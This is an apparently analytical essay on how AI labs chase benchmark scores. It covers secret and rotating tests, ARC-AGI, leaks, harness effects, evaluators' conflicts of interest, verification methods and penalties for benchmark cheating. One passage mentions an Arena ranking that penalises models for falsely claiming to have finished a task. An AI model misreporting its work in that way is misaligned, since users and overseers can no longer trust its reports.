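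Competition can make this worse. Haupt and colleagues analyse two equally good labs that compete for a prize when only the winner's model goes into use, so society benefits from only one lab's effort. With the same w and x, the best prize makes each lab try as hard as a single lab would at a weight of 5, which produces a value of 200 at a total cost of 100. A prize that made each lab try as hard as a single lab would at a weight of 10 would produce a value of 400 at a total cost of 400. The designer can't cut the prize, because it comes from customers and investors. In practice, many companies use models from several labs, so the loser's effort is rarely a complete waste.

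The formula assumes that an extra point has the same social value however the lab obtained it. If a lab can raise its score with little effort by teaching the model the test's format, x will be large but the extra points will have almost no social value. The designer would then have to set w close to zero, and would need to know that the lab was doing this.

Haupt and colleagues estimated what it costs to improve a model with 4 billion parameters on items from several public benchmarks. Fine-tuning on worked examples was the cheapest method for 50% of the items, reinforcement learning (practice with automatic grading) for 35%, and more general pretraining for 14%. Improving performance on an item by 10% would cost about $385 at the tenth percentile, $4,200 at the median and $36,000 at the ninetieth percentile. A benchmark that counts all items equally therefore encourages labs to work on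 whatever fine-tuning can fix cheaply. The estimates use public cloud prices and a model far smaller than the leading ones, so they are more useful for comparing items than for predicting a lab's spending.

An item's social value is even harder to establish. Haupt and colleagues based it on a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. By that measure, every mathematics item was worth less than at least one item from the general-knowledge tests. Scientists might well disagree, and a designer who used the formula would have to decide whose preferences to count.

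### What labs spend

The best public figures on spending are for reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and a program grades the results. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year. The report does not establish how much Anthropic went on to spend.

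Because these environments are slow to build, labs buy many of them from outside companies. According to SemiAnalysis, the data contractor Scale AI, whose customers included all the major labs, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024. Scale later made SWE-Bench Pro, so it has both sold training data to labs and written a test for their models. The major labs also make environments in-house, according to an Andreessen Horowitz investor quoted by Shafaq News, and contractors' revenue doesn't include that work.

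None of these figures shows how much labs spend on benchmarks, because the same training can have other uses. Practice placing orders on a copy of a shopping website, for example, could help a model on a computer-use test, in a customer's office, or both. There is no public evidence of what share of any lab's budget goes to practice for particular benchmarks, so the case that labs spend too much on them rests mainly on their incentives.

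### Does the effort build real skill?

Labs could object, with some justification, that a model which practises for a coding test also becomes better at coding. For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers ranked documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trained a simple classifier to recognise the top tenth, and used it to select training data. Models trained on data that matched the target tasks improved. Selecting relevant training data is a sensible way to teach a skill as well as to prepare for a test.

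Wang and Heckel's results are less favourable to the labs. They compared Qwen2.5-Math models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the original reports, the fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model beat the base model by an average of 27 points, but the gap almost disappeared once all the models had received the same extra training. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers and kept its lead.

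Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the reported gains came from familiarity with the task. But the extra training was itself practice at mathematics, so the base models may have gained real skill from it, as the fine-tuned versions had earlier. Either way, a 27-point lead that a base model can erase by training without an answer key is weak evidence of which model has more potential, though it may still matter to a customer who wants to use the model immediately.

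Practice that improves a model's real skill can also cost more than the improvement is worth. In an earlier example, practice raised the weak lab's score from 50% to 70% and its accuracy on fresh ledgers from 50% to 62%. Suppose the practice costs $5 million and each point of real accuracy is worth $300,000 to customers. The 12-point gain in accuracy is then worth $3.6 million to them, less than the practice cost, so the lab has over-invested. It may still go ahead, because convincing buyers that it is strong brings in an extra $6 million. If each point were worth $500,000, customers would gain $6 million and the practice would be worthwhile.

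Tune-before-test could also discourage practice of this second kind. If the evaluator gives every model the same bookkeeping course before the test, a lab that had already taught its model bookkeeping gets little credit for it, even though its customers would have had a better model from the first day. Reducing labs' incentive to over-invest in scores this way would also reduce their incentive to teach their models skills that the evaluator will supply.

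## Do secret and changing tests restore the signal?

Evaluators can give every model the same practice, or they can hide the test items so that no lab knows exactly what to practise. A model can't recite questions it has never seen, whereas it may recite a public test set from memory, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* showed.

Hiding the items also makes narrow practice more expensive. Suppose a ledger can contain ten kinds of error, and $100,000 of practice makes a model 10 points more accurate on one kind. If the institute publishes a test with only two kinds, a lab can gain 10 points for $200,000. If the lab doesn't know which two kinds the test will use, the same $200,000 raises its expected score by only 2 points. To be sure of gaining 10 points, it has to spend $1 million on all ten kinds, which makes its model 10 points better across all of them. A strong lab whose model already handles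 all ten kinds doesn't need the practice. Hiding the items therefore raises the cost of a good score mainly for weak labs, which is what Spence's condition requires.

### What the lab expects

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models an evaluator who wants AI systems to do well on every task people value but knows only some of those tasks. The developer cares only about its score and may know tasks that the evaluator doesn't. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer builds its system, and the evaluator runs the test.

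If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, other tasks can't affect the score, so the developer has no reason to work on them. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such list, there are some missing tasks for which the developer's best choice is not the best for society. This is a worst-case result, because the proof adds a missing task that matters more than everything on the list and that a different model does best. Other omissions might do little harm. For example, practice with ledgers might also make a model better at payroll, even if payroll isn't on the list.

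Drawing test tasks at random and in secret can lead a lab to train even for tasks the evaluator can't test. Suppose customers value four kinds of work equally (ledgers, invoices, payroll and tax), but the evaluator can test only ledgers and invoices. If the evaluator publishes that fact, the lab will train for those two. If it draws a task in secret after the lab has built its model, and the lab thinks any of the four could come up, the lab does best to train for all four. But a lab that correctly guesses which two the evaluator can test will ignore payroll and tax, just as if the list were public.

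Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is at most 4B times the distance between what the lab expects and what people value. B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make on any task. The distance is the share of weight that would have to move to make the two match. It is 0 if the lab expects all four kinds of work equally, and 0.5 if it expects only ledgers and invoices. The loss cannot exceed B, so the bound is useful only for distances below a quarter.

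### Leaks and noise

A lab that sees the drawn tasks after each round gradually learns what the evaluator tends to ask. If payroll never comes up, the lab will stop preparing for it. Suppose the lab knows every task that exists and starts out expecting exactly what people value. Truong and colleagues show that the loss is then at most

4Bm / (m + F),

where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and F is the number that exist. The fraction m/(m + F) is the weight that the lab now gives to past tests rather than to its original view.

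With 1,000 tasks in total and 20 revealed per round, the bound is 0.36B after five rounds. The bound stops being useful once m exceeds a third of F, which happens after about 16 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes the score noisier. The table assumes that a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, and that the evaluator has many more tasks than it draws.

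| Tasks per round | Standard error of the score | Largest possible loss after 5 rounds | Rounds for which the bound is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 points | 0.10B | 66 |
| 20 | 7 points | 0.36B | 16 |
| 100 | 3 points | B | 3 |

Only the largest of these tests could detect the several-point gaps that often separate good models, and its bound holds for just three rounds.

These are upper limits, and the real loss could be much smaller. A slightly tighter version of the same proof replaces 4B with 2B, which would keep the bound useful for almost 50 rounds at 20 tasks per round. But the proof assumes that the lab gives its original view as much weight as 1,000 observed tasks. If that weight were only 100 tasks, the bound would be useless by the second round.

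The evaluator can also change what it tests. Suppose it shifts a tenth of the test's weight towards neglected tasks each round. The lab's older observations then go out of date, and its useful knowledge levels off at about 200 tasks, which holds the bound at 0.67B. Truong and colleagues also show that the loss can shrink over time as the test comes to match what people value. For this to happen, the evaluator has to find out what it has neglected, for example from users' complaints.

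They offer a formula for the best number of tasks per round, but it adds the squared error of the score to the loss from leaks with equal weight. With the numbers above, it gives three tasks, which would leave the score with a standard error of 17 points. The formula is more useful for its general lesson that an evaluator who updates a test faster can safely reveal more of it.

### Two simulations

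Truong and colleagues tested their theory on tasks based on MMLU-Pro. They estimated eight underlying skills from 48 models' results on 13,542 questions. They then simulated a developer with a limited capacity to divide among those skills, and an evaluator who knew 90 of 400 tasks. Those 90 tasks covered only four of the skills.

When the evaluator published its tasks, the simulated developer neglected the other four skills, no matter how many tasks were on the list. When the evaluator drew tasks at random, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best possible result. Developers who knew about fewer skills did worse. Over 200 rounds without updates, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With updates of 10% or 20% per round, the loss peaked and then fell.

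The tasks came from real test results, but a formula simulated the developer's behavior using the theory's assumptions. The experiment shows that the theory's predictions hold for a realistic set of tasks if the developer behaves as assumed. It is not evidence of how OpenAI or Google would respond to a secret test.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the first study, simulated a market of labs, customers, investors and regulators and found a less consistent benefit. When all 13 benchmarks in the simulation went from public to private, the gap between a model's score and its customers' satisfaction shrank on ten and widened on three.

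The private tests weighted skills slightly differently from the public ones. For example, the private test of clinical reasoning gave more credit for general reasoning, where the simulated labs had invested heavily, and less for medical knowledge. Scores rose without making customers better off. When the private tests kept the public tests' mix of skills, no benchmark's gap consistently grew or shrank. Secrecy mattered in this simulation mostly because it changed what the tests measured, whereas in *Strategic Evaluation* it works by changing what the lab does. Dave and colleagues chose the weights themselves and treat their results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards.

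### Hidden puzzles

ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, runs some of the best-documented hidden tests. It publishes some puzzles and keeps others secret in two sets. To test commercial models, it sends the "semi-private" set to the labs' servers, under agreements that the labs won't keep the data. It saves the fully private set for a competition in which teams submit systems that run without internet access.

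In 2025, the winning team scored 24% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later, four teams passed 85% and the best scored 91.25%. The teams are unlikely to have seen the private puzzles, so memorized answers probably don't explain the rise.

Developers could still have trained their models for puzzles like ARC's hidden ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model can overfit to hidden puzzles if they are too similar to the public ones. Chollet and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. Its training data had evidently included a lot of ARC material, but the researchers could not tell how much this helped.

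At least part of the rise probably reflects better problem-solving. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Several AI agents separately wrote and tested small programs for each puzzle, and another agent then revised their answers. Frieder credits a combination of many design and training choices rather than any single trick.

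ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores on the semi-private set of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Secrecy made the test harder to rehearse but couldn't keep it at a useful difficulty. The early scores were too low to separate the leading models, and within about six months the best model scored too high for the test to measure its further progress.

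### Refreshed tests and split tests

Evaluators can also keep replacing the items. LiveBench, for example, was built to update its tasks monthly from recent sources. New items make memorized answers useless, but Truong and colleagues' theory implies that a lab can still learn what kind of item to expect. If the institute wrote 500 new ledgers a month in the same format, a lab that had memorized the old ones would lose its advantage, but a lab that had trained on 50,000 similar ledgers would keep most of its own. ARC Prize tries to address both problems by releasing a new version of its test about once a year.

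A third design publishes some items and hides the rest. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has a public part, a hidden part, and a reserve of 672 items that will replace the hidden part if it leaks. Among 13 models, scores on the public and hidden parts differed by 0.05 points on average and by 0.16 at most. If a new model scores much higher on the public part than on the hidden part, it was probably trained on the public items.

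This check can miss a lot. Suppose the institute publishes 250 ledgers and hides another 250. For a model that gets about 70% right, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 4 points, so only a leak that raised the public score by more than about 8 points would stand out. Training on similar ledgers would raise both scores and leave no gap, and so would a leak of both halves. ARC Prize therefore treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that its semi-private puzzles have leaked.

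Each score reported on a hidden test also reveals some information about the answers. If a team changes one answer and its score rises, the team learns that the new answer is right. By 2024, organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private ARC tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

With so many entries, the top score is probably also partly due to luck, as in best-of-N selection. Kaggle, the website that hosts the competition, reduces both problems by showing teams a live score on one part of the test and basing the final ranking on another part.

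### The cost of secrecy

When the items are secret, outsiders can't check them for faults. Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro had many broken tasks, and an outside auditor found some of them by reading the public items. Scale also runs SEAL, a group of leaderboards based on unpublished tests. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, point out that researchers can't reproduce SEAL's results, study errors on particular items, or confirm that no model had seen the items. So outsiders can't easily judge how well SEAL has worked, and if its tests had as many faults as SWE-Bench Pro, Scale might be the only one able to find out.

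Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's questions secret but publishing its design, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. Their example is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Its owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

This advice is sensible, but it conflicts with part of the theory in *Strategic Evaluation*, in which a lab works on payroll and tax because it wrongly thinks the evaluator might test them. A detailed public design would correct that mistake and remove the lab's reason to work on them. The institute could avoid this by announcing only that it tests "bookkeeping", but buyers would then know less about what the score means.

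Keeping the test questions secret from the lab is also difficult. Companies submit their face-recognition algorithms to the US standards agency NIST, which tests them on its own private data. AI labs rarely hand over their leading models, so the evaluator has to send its questions to the lab's servers, where the lab could log them. Even a lab that has promised not to keep the questions might accidentally include some in its training data.

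Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tested a way to run an evaluator's questions on a lab's model without showing the questions to the lab or the model to the evaluator. Both sides send their material to a secure enclave, a computing environment whose hardware encrypts everything in memory. Before sending anything, each side checks a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software. The evaluator gets the overall results, and the enclave then shuts down. In the pilot, the researchers used this method to run private safety questions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

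The evaluators still had to trust that the cloud provider and the chip makers would not collude. Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, and it employs many of the researchers. The pilot used one of Google's lighter models, so it doesn't show how much the method would cost for the largest ones. An enclave also can't stop a lab from learning from its scores.

Finally, secrecy gives the owner of a test more power over the result. Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same hidden games with two different harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep written notes as it plays. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. At low effort, switching from the standard harness to the other one raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0%.

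In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness held back GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize now reports results from both the standard harness and developers' own tools, and labels them. The standard results are better for comparing labs under equal conditions, and the others are better for judging what a model can do with its developer's tools. A benchmark owner that published only one of Astra's two scores could have made it look either far from perfect or almost flawless, and nobody else could have run the hidden games to check.

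The owner also decides which models to test. In early September, Willison noted that Fable 5 still had no published score on ARC-AGI-3, so readers couldn't compare it with Astra. ARC Prize's policy limits the cost of a semi-private run to $10,000, yet each of the 12 Astra runs in its results cost more than $17,000. Readers can spot that exception because ARC Prize publishes its rules and costs. If an owner published only a ranking, readers couldn't tell when it had made an exception.

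## Can outside checks and penalties make reported scores believable?

A reported score is easier to believe if outsiders would probably catch a false one and the lab would then lose more than it had hoped to gain. In the example of two bookkeeping labs, a weak lab earns an extra $6 million by convincing buyers that it is strong. Suppose it does this by entering a better model than the one it sells, and outsiders catch 10% of labs that do this. A lab that gets caught loses the $6 million and pays a penalty. The penalty must exceed $54 million for cheating to lose money on average. If outsiders catch half of the labs that cheat, a penalty of just over $6 million is enough.

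Better detection is also safer for honest labs. A careless evaluator could wrongly accuse one by leaving out a prompt that the developer recommends. Suppose an honest lab is falsely accused 5% of the time, and then loses its $6 million gain and pays the penalty. On average, an honest score is worth $3 million to a strong lab under the $54 million penalty and $5.4 million under the $6 million one. If evaluators accused honest labs as often as they caught cheats, no penalty would separate the two.

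### Rules for reporting

The simplest rule is to publish every result. In the earlier example, the best of 27 copies of one model scored about 20 points too high. If the evaluator publishes all 27 scores, readers can average them, and the average has a standard error of about 2 points.

Under Arena's rules, it cannot pause or end a test of a public model once the test begins, and it releases the score when the test is complete. But it also allows private tests of unreleased models, which Singh and colleagues said benefited only a handful of developers. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that any developer may submit as many public and private variants as Arena has room for. Small labs have the same permission but fewer variants to submit. Even a complete ban on private tests would not stop a lab from comparing versions in-house on its own imitation of the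 test.

Another rule would require labs to register their plans before testing, including the benchmarks, harness, effort level and number of attempts. Medicine has tried registration. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared large heart-disease trials funded by one US institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of 25 published later, when registration had become standard. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole fall.

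Registration would stop a lab from choosing its benchmarks after seeing the results. If two equally good labs each registered the same 20 benchmarks, each would report about ten wins and ten losses, whereas now each can publish only its wins. But a lab can run a public benchmark overnight, see its score, and register the plan the next morning, while a drug company can't secretly run a trial on thousands of patients before registering it. Registration therefore works best when someone else holds the test items, or when the evaluator fixes the list of tests in advance, as CAISI did for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

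Ganhotra proposes a third rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what its makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would include a separate score for that part. Suppose 60 of the 500 ledgers have leaked and a model scores 73% overall. A score of 70% on the other 440 would show that the leaked ledgers raised the overall score by about three points.

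A trail of task-level records would make SWE-Bench Pro scores more informative. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken, but Ganhotra points out that it did not publish the labels for individual tasks. Outsiders can therefore tell only that a model with a headline score of 80.3% passed between roughly 70% and 100% of the sound tasks. With OpenAI's labels and the model's result on each task, anyone could calculate a single figure.

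Labs already make some disclosures of this kind. OpenAI put an asterisk on GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score in its launch post, noting that labs had seen evidence of memorization. Anthropic said in a footnote for Opus 4.7 that its screens had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Ganhotra complains that both labs went on reporting the scores. These warnings are useful, but readers can't tell from them how many points are in doubt.

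An audit trail mostly describes the test, so readers would learn little from it about how a lab prepared its model. A lab that had trained on 50,000 similar ledgers could still publish a flawless audit trail. Ganhotra wants the same standard for labs' internal benchmarks, but readers cannot see the items in those benchmarks, so they would also have to trust the lab's description of them.

### Who pays the evaluators

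An independent evaluator takes control of the test away from the lab, but it needs money and access, which labs can supply. A lab can be both a customer of Artificial Analysis and a subject of its public ranking. Artificial Analysis serves companies choosing AI products and AI companies that want private benchmarking, according to Summify's summary of an interview with its founders. Its 2025 brochure offered labs and businesses subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter, as well as "AI Launch Support", which included performance metrics, brand assets and "independent validation".

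Some of the company's investors also have ties to labs. Artificial Analysis lists among its backers Adam D'Angelo, who has served on OpenAI's board, and Nat Friedman, who joined Meta in 2025. None of this shows that it favours anyone. Its index put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 37 after a revision, 20 points behind OpenAI's Astra, which is evidence against a bias towards Meta.

Evaluators usually test closed models through the developer's servers, which can be expensive. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that the cost of testing reasoning models makes independent evaluation difficult for start-ups and academic labs. The Hacker News user ofirpress says AI labs sometimes offer free credits, but usually only to benchmarks that are already popular. Another user in the same discussion worried that a lab could recognise an evaluator's account and give its requests special treatment.

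One defence is to buy access anonymously and run the test again. In that discussion, a backer of Artificial Analysis who goes by swyx online said the company does such "mystery shopper" checks. On the ledger test, luck typically shifts a model's score by about one point between runs, so a difference of more than three points between the official account and the anonymous one would be suspicious. These checks can't detect a lab that gives every customer the same model but has trained it for the test.

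Epoch AI has taken money from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for specific projects. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and Epoch AI still published an unwelcome result for o3 on that benchmark, although secrecy about the funding had already damaged trust.

Government institutes don't depend on labs for revenue, and their conflicts of interest are more likely to be political. CAISI belongs to the US government, which wants American labs to stay ahead, and its reports on DeepSeek and Z.ai compared Chinese models with American ones. Government institutes can test open-weight models without permission, but they need a developer's cooperation to examine a closed model beyond what any customer can do. Non-profit evaluators can also face conditions on access. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

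### Shopping for a good rating

A seller can bias published ratings even if every rater is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) showed this with a model in which the seller of an asset gets several credit ratings and publishes only the best. Each rating is right on average, but the best of several is too high on average, as in best-of-N selection. The seller gains little from shopping around when an asset is simple, because the raters nearly agree, but gains more as assets become more complex and the raters disagree more.

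The table shows how far the highest rating exceeds a model's true score on average, if the raters' errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Ratings the lab can choose from | Raters typically err by 2 points | Raters typically err by 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 9.3 points |

More competition between raters makes the bias worse, because the seller has more ratings to choose from. Buyers who understand this can discount the published rating, but those who take it at face value will pay too much. Skreta and Veldkamp found that having investors pay for ratings reduces the bias. But each investor may wait for someone else to pay, and the market for ratings could collapse.

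AI evaluators disagree enough that a lab can benefit from choosing which one to quote. For example, Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI differed on how GPT-6 Astra compares with Claude Fable 5.1, so each lab could quote the result that suited it. But both evaluators publish most of their ratings whether or not the lab likes them, so a lab can leave a bad rating out of its announcement but can't suppress it. A buyer who checks several public rankings avoids most of the bias from selective quoting.

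Private evaluations fit the model more closely, because the lab sees the result first and can withhold it. Several evaluators now sell them. Design Arena, which ranks AI models on design work, gets most of its revenue from a small number of large customers, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Leading labs pay it for private evaluations and launch-day benchmarking. With about ten employees and a $7.9 million seed round, it probably could not afford to lose many of those customers. There is no direct evidence that labs have bought several private evaluations of one AI model and published only the best, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if they had.

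### Arena's customers

Arena is now the largest test of whether an evaluator can stay neutral while selling to the labs it ranks. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and launched a paid evaluation service in September 2025. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that its annualized revenue rose from $30 million in December to $100 million in June 2026. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the users of Arena's evaluations. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

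In its description of a podcast episode, TechCrunch asks whether Arena has a conflict of interest in taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and calls the companies that Arena ranks its "backers". But the investors named in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) are venture capital firms and the investment arms of companies such as Salesforce and Dell, so the labs probably pay Arena mainly for evaluations. One investor, Andreessen Horowitz, also owns part of OpenAI. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told TechCrunch that customers pay for what they use, so a lab unhappy with its rank could quickly cut its spending.

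Arena's defence is that no developer can pay to add or remove a model on the public leaderboard. Web Directions' *[State of Evals] LMArena’s $1.7B Vision* describes the leaderboard as a "charity" and a loss leader for the paid business. This gives Arena a reason to protect it, since labs would pay less for evaluations from a company whose ranking nobody believed. But the defence covers only direct payment. Arena also decides how often each model appears, which older models to retire and how many private variants to accept, and any of these decisions could help a large customer without anyone altering a score.

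*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Arena described itself as the neutral third party the world needs when it announced the October round. Arena also launched a ranking of how well models stick to what users asked for, which penalises faults such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models came near the top, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. If Anthropic is a customer, as TechCrunch's description implies, paying Arena did not get it first place. Testing whether payments affect rankings would mean comparing each lab's rank on Arena with its rank elsewhere and with what it pays Arena, but the payments aren't public.

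### Proving that a model earned its score

Cryptography could remove the need to trust the lab or the evaluator about what happened during a test. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove they did a calculation correctly without revealing the data they used. For the ledger test, the lab would publish a fingerprint of its model, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single parameter. It would then run the test and publish a proof that the model with this fingerprint produced answers that score 73%. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the model.

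*Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) describes a system of this kind. The main obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per answer, proofs for 500 short answers would take 125 hours. Methods have probably improved since then, but the leading models are much larger and write much longer answers.

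Secure hardware needs far less computation. A secure enclave, like the one Trask and colleagues used to test a Google model privately, runs the model at close to normal speed and signs a statement of which software and model it ran. Readers then have to trust the hardware. In October 2025, researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD machines. The attacker needs physical access, so an enclave meant to convince people who distrust a lab should run outside that lab's data centre.

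Either method would have exposed Meta's switch of Llama 4 models on Arena, because the two models would have had different fingerprints. Customers of a closed model would also need proof that the model they are using has the same fingerprint as the one tested. The lab could provide this proof by running the model in a secure enclave that signs each answer.

Neither method shows how the model came to score 73%. A lab could publish a valid proof for the luckiest of 27 versions it tested, or for a model that had memorized every ledger.

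The order of events can rule out memorized answers. If the lab publishes the model's fingerprint in June and the institute writes the ledgers in July, the model cannot have trained on them. The model would also have to run without web access, so that it could not look up the answers. This would still not rule out practice on 50,000 similar ledgers. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways for a developer to prove what data it trained on. But even with a complete and truthful list, people would still disagree about whether the developer had used the similar ledgers to teach bookkeeping or to prepare the model for the test.

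### Disqualification and fines

SPEC, a non-profit consortium of computer companies and universities, publishes widely used tests of processor speed. The results depend partly on the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the processor. In a notice attached to a 2023 result, SPEC ruled that the compiler had used advance knowledge of one test program's code and data to speed up that program in a way that had "narrow applicability". The compiler was Intel's, and the notice now accompanies more than 2,600 results, according to Tom's Hardware.

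Club386's *Intel is accused of cheating its CPU performance but not by AMD* cites an estimate that the trick raised one overall score by 9% and another by about 4%. Each overall score is the geometric mean of ten programs' results, so a 9% gain from one program means that program ran about 2.4 times as fast. SPEC stopped publishing results that used the trick, but it kept the old ones in its database for reference and did not fine Intel. The results were for processors from 2022 and 2023, so many buyers had presumably already made their choice.

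SPEC's rules encourage optimizations that help many programs, not just the benchmark. This is similar to the distinction between teaching a model bookkeeping and training it for one test. SPEC can enforce its rules because companies have to disclose the compiler and settings behind each result, so others can try the same compiler on different programs. AI labs disclose much less about training, and no consortium has rules that bind them all.

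Some phone makers have lost places in rankings for a cruder trick, in which their phones detected a benchmark app by name and ran faster while it was open. In 2018, UL tested several Huawei phones with the public version of its graphics benchmark, 3DMark, and an identical private version with a different name. Scores on the public version were up to 47% higher, and UL removed the phones from its rankings. This was a nearly perfect audit because both versions gave the phones exactly the same work. Evaluators can't disguise an AI test as easily, because a model may recognise the style of the questions even without the benchmark's name.

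At least one AI lab has also been penalised. In 2015, the Chinese company Baidu announced a record result on the ImageNet image-classification test, with an error rate of 4.58% against Google's 4.82%. The organisers allowed two submissions a week, but found that Baidu had made at least 200 in about six months, using some 30 accounts. They asked it not to submit again for a year. Baidu apologised and dismissed the team's leader. The organisers could detect the extra submissions because they held the answers and every submission went through their server.

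Penalties for today's leading labs have been milder. After Meta entered its customized Llama 4 on Arena, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena changed its rules but did not mention a suspension in the statement. The public version ranked about 30 places lower, and the embarrassment may have hurt Meta more than a short ban would have. No regulator appears to have penalised a leading lab for a benchmark claim.

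The closest legal case involves Workado, a much smaller company that advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate at telling human writing from AI writing. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. The FTC alleged that Workado's model was trained only to classify academic writing. The case resembles a lab advertising bookkeeping skill based on a test it has practised for.

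On August 28, 2025, the FTC approved a final order against Workado, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The order forbids the company from making claims about its detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement, and report to the FTC for several years. The announcements mention no fine. A later violation could cost up to $53,088, less than 1% of the $6 million at stake in the bookkeeping example, although the total could grow if the FTC counted many violations.

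A case like the one against Workado would be harder to win against a leading lab. Workado made a claim about accuracy in general, and one independent test contradicted it. A lab that reports 80.3% on a named benchmark is usually reporting that number truthfully, even if the score is inflated. The FTC would have to show that customers took the score as a promise about how the model would perform on their own work, and that the lab lacked evidence for that promise. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing and will probably require information about a model's training as well as its testing. If so, a lab could have to show a regulator the records of how it prepared its model for the benchmark, which it never shows its customers.

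## Can feats, paid work and guarantees replace test scores?

An accurately reported score can still come from a model that was trained for the test. Some other signals are harder to produce without the capability itself, either because nobody knows the answer in advance or because the seller loses money when the product fails.

### Solved problems

In November 2026, AI models settled several questions that had been open for decades. One was VP ≠ VNP, Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. For a table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, the two formulas still differ only in their signs. The determinant can be computed quickly, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot. For a table with m rows, the best proven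 minimum for the permanent had stayed at about m² log m steps for over 40 years, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Models from Anthropic and OpenAI then each proved that the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial in m.

OpenAI also released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the claim that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimization.

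No model could have memorized these results, because they didn't exist yet. They also meet Spence's condition, that a signal must be harder for weaker senders to produce, unusually well. A weak lab can gain a few points on a test by buying practice ledgers, but practicing the format won't help if its model can't find the proof.

Outsiders can check such a result even if they distrust the lab. All three results come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Anthropic's version of VP ≠ VNP has about 73,000 lines and OpenAI's has 440,000. Lean doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people meant, so a mathematician still has to compare the formal statement with the original conjecture, which takes far less work than reading the whole proof.

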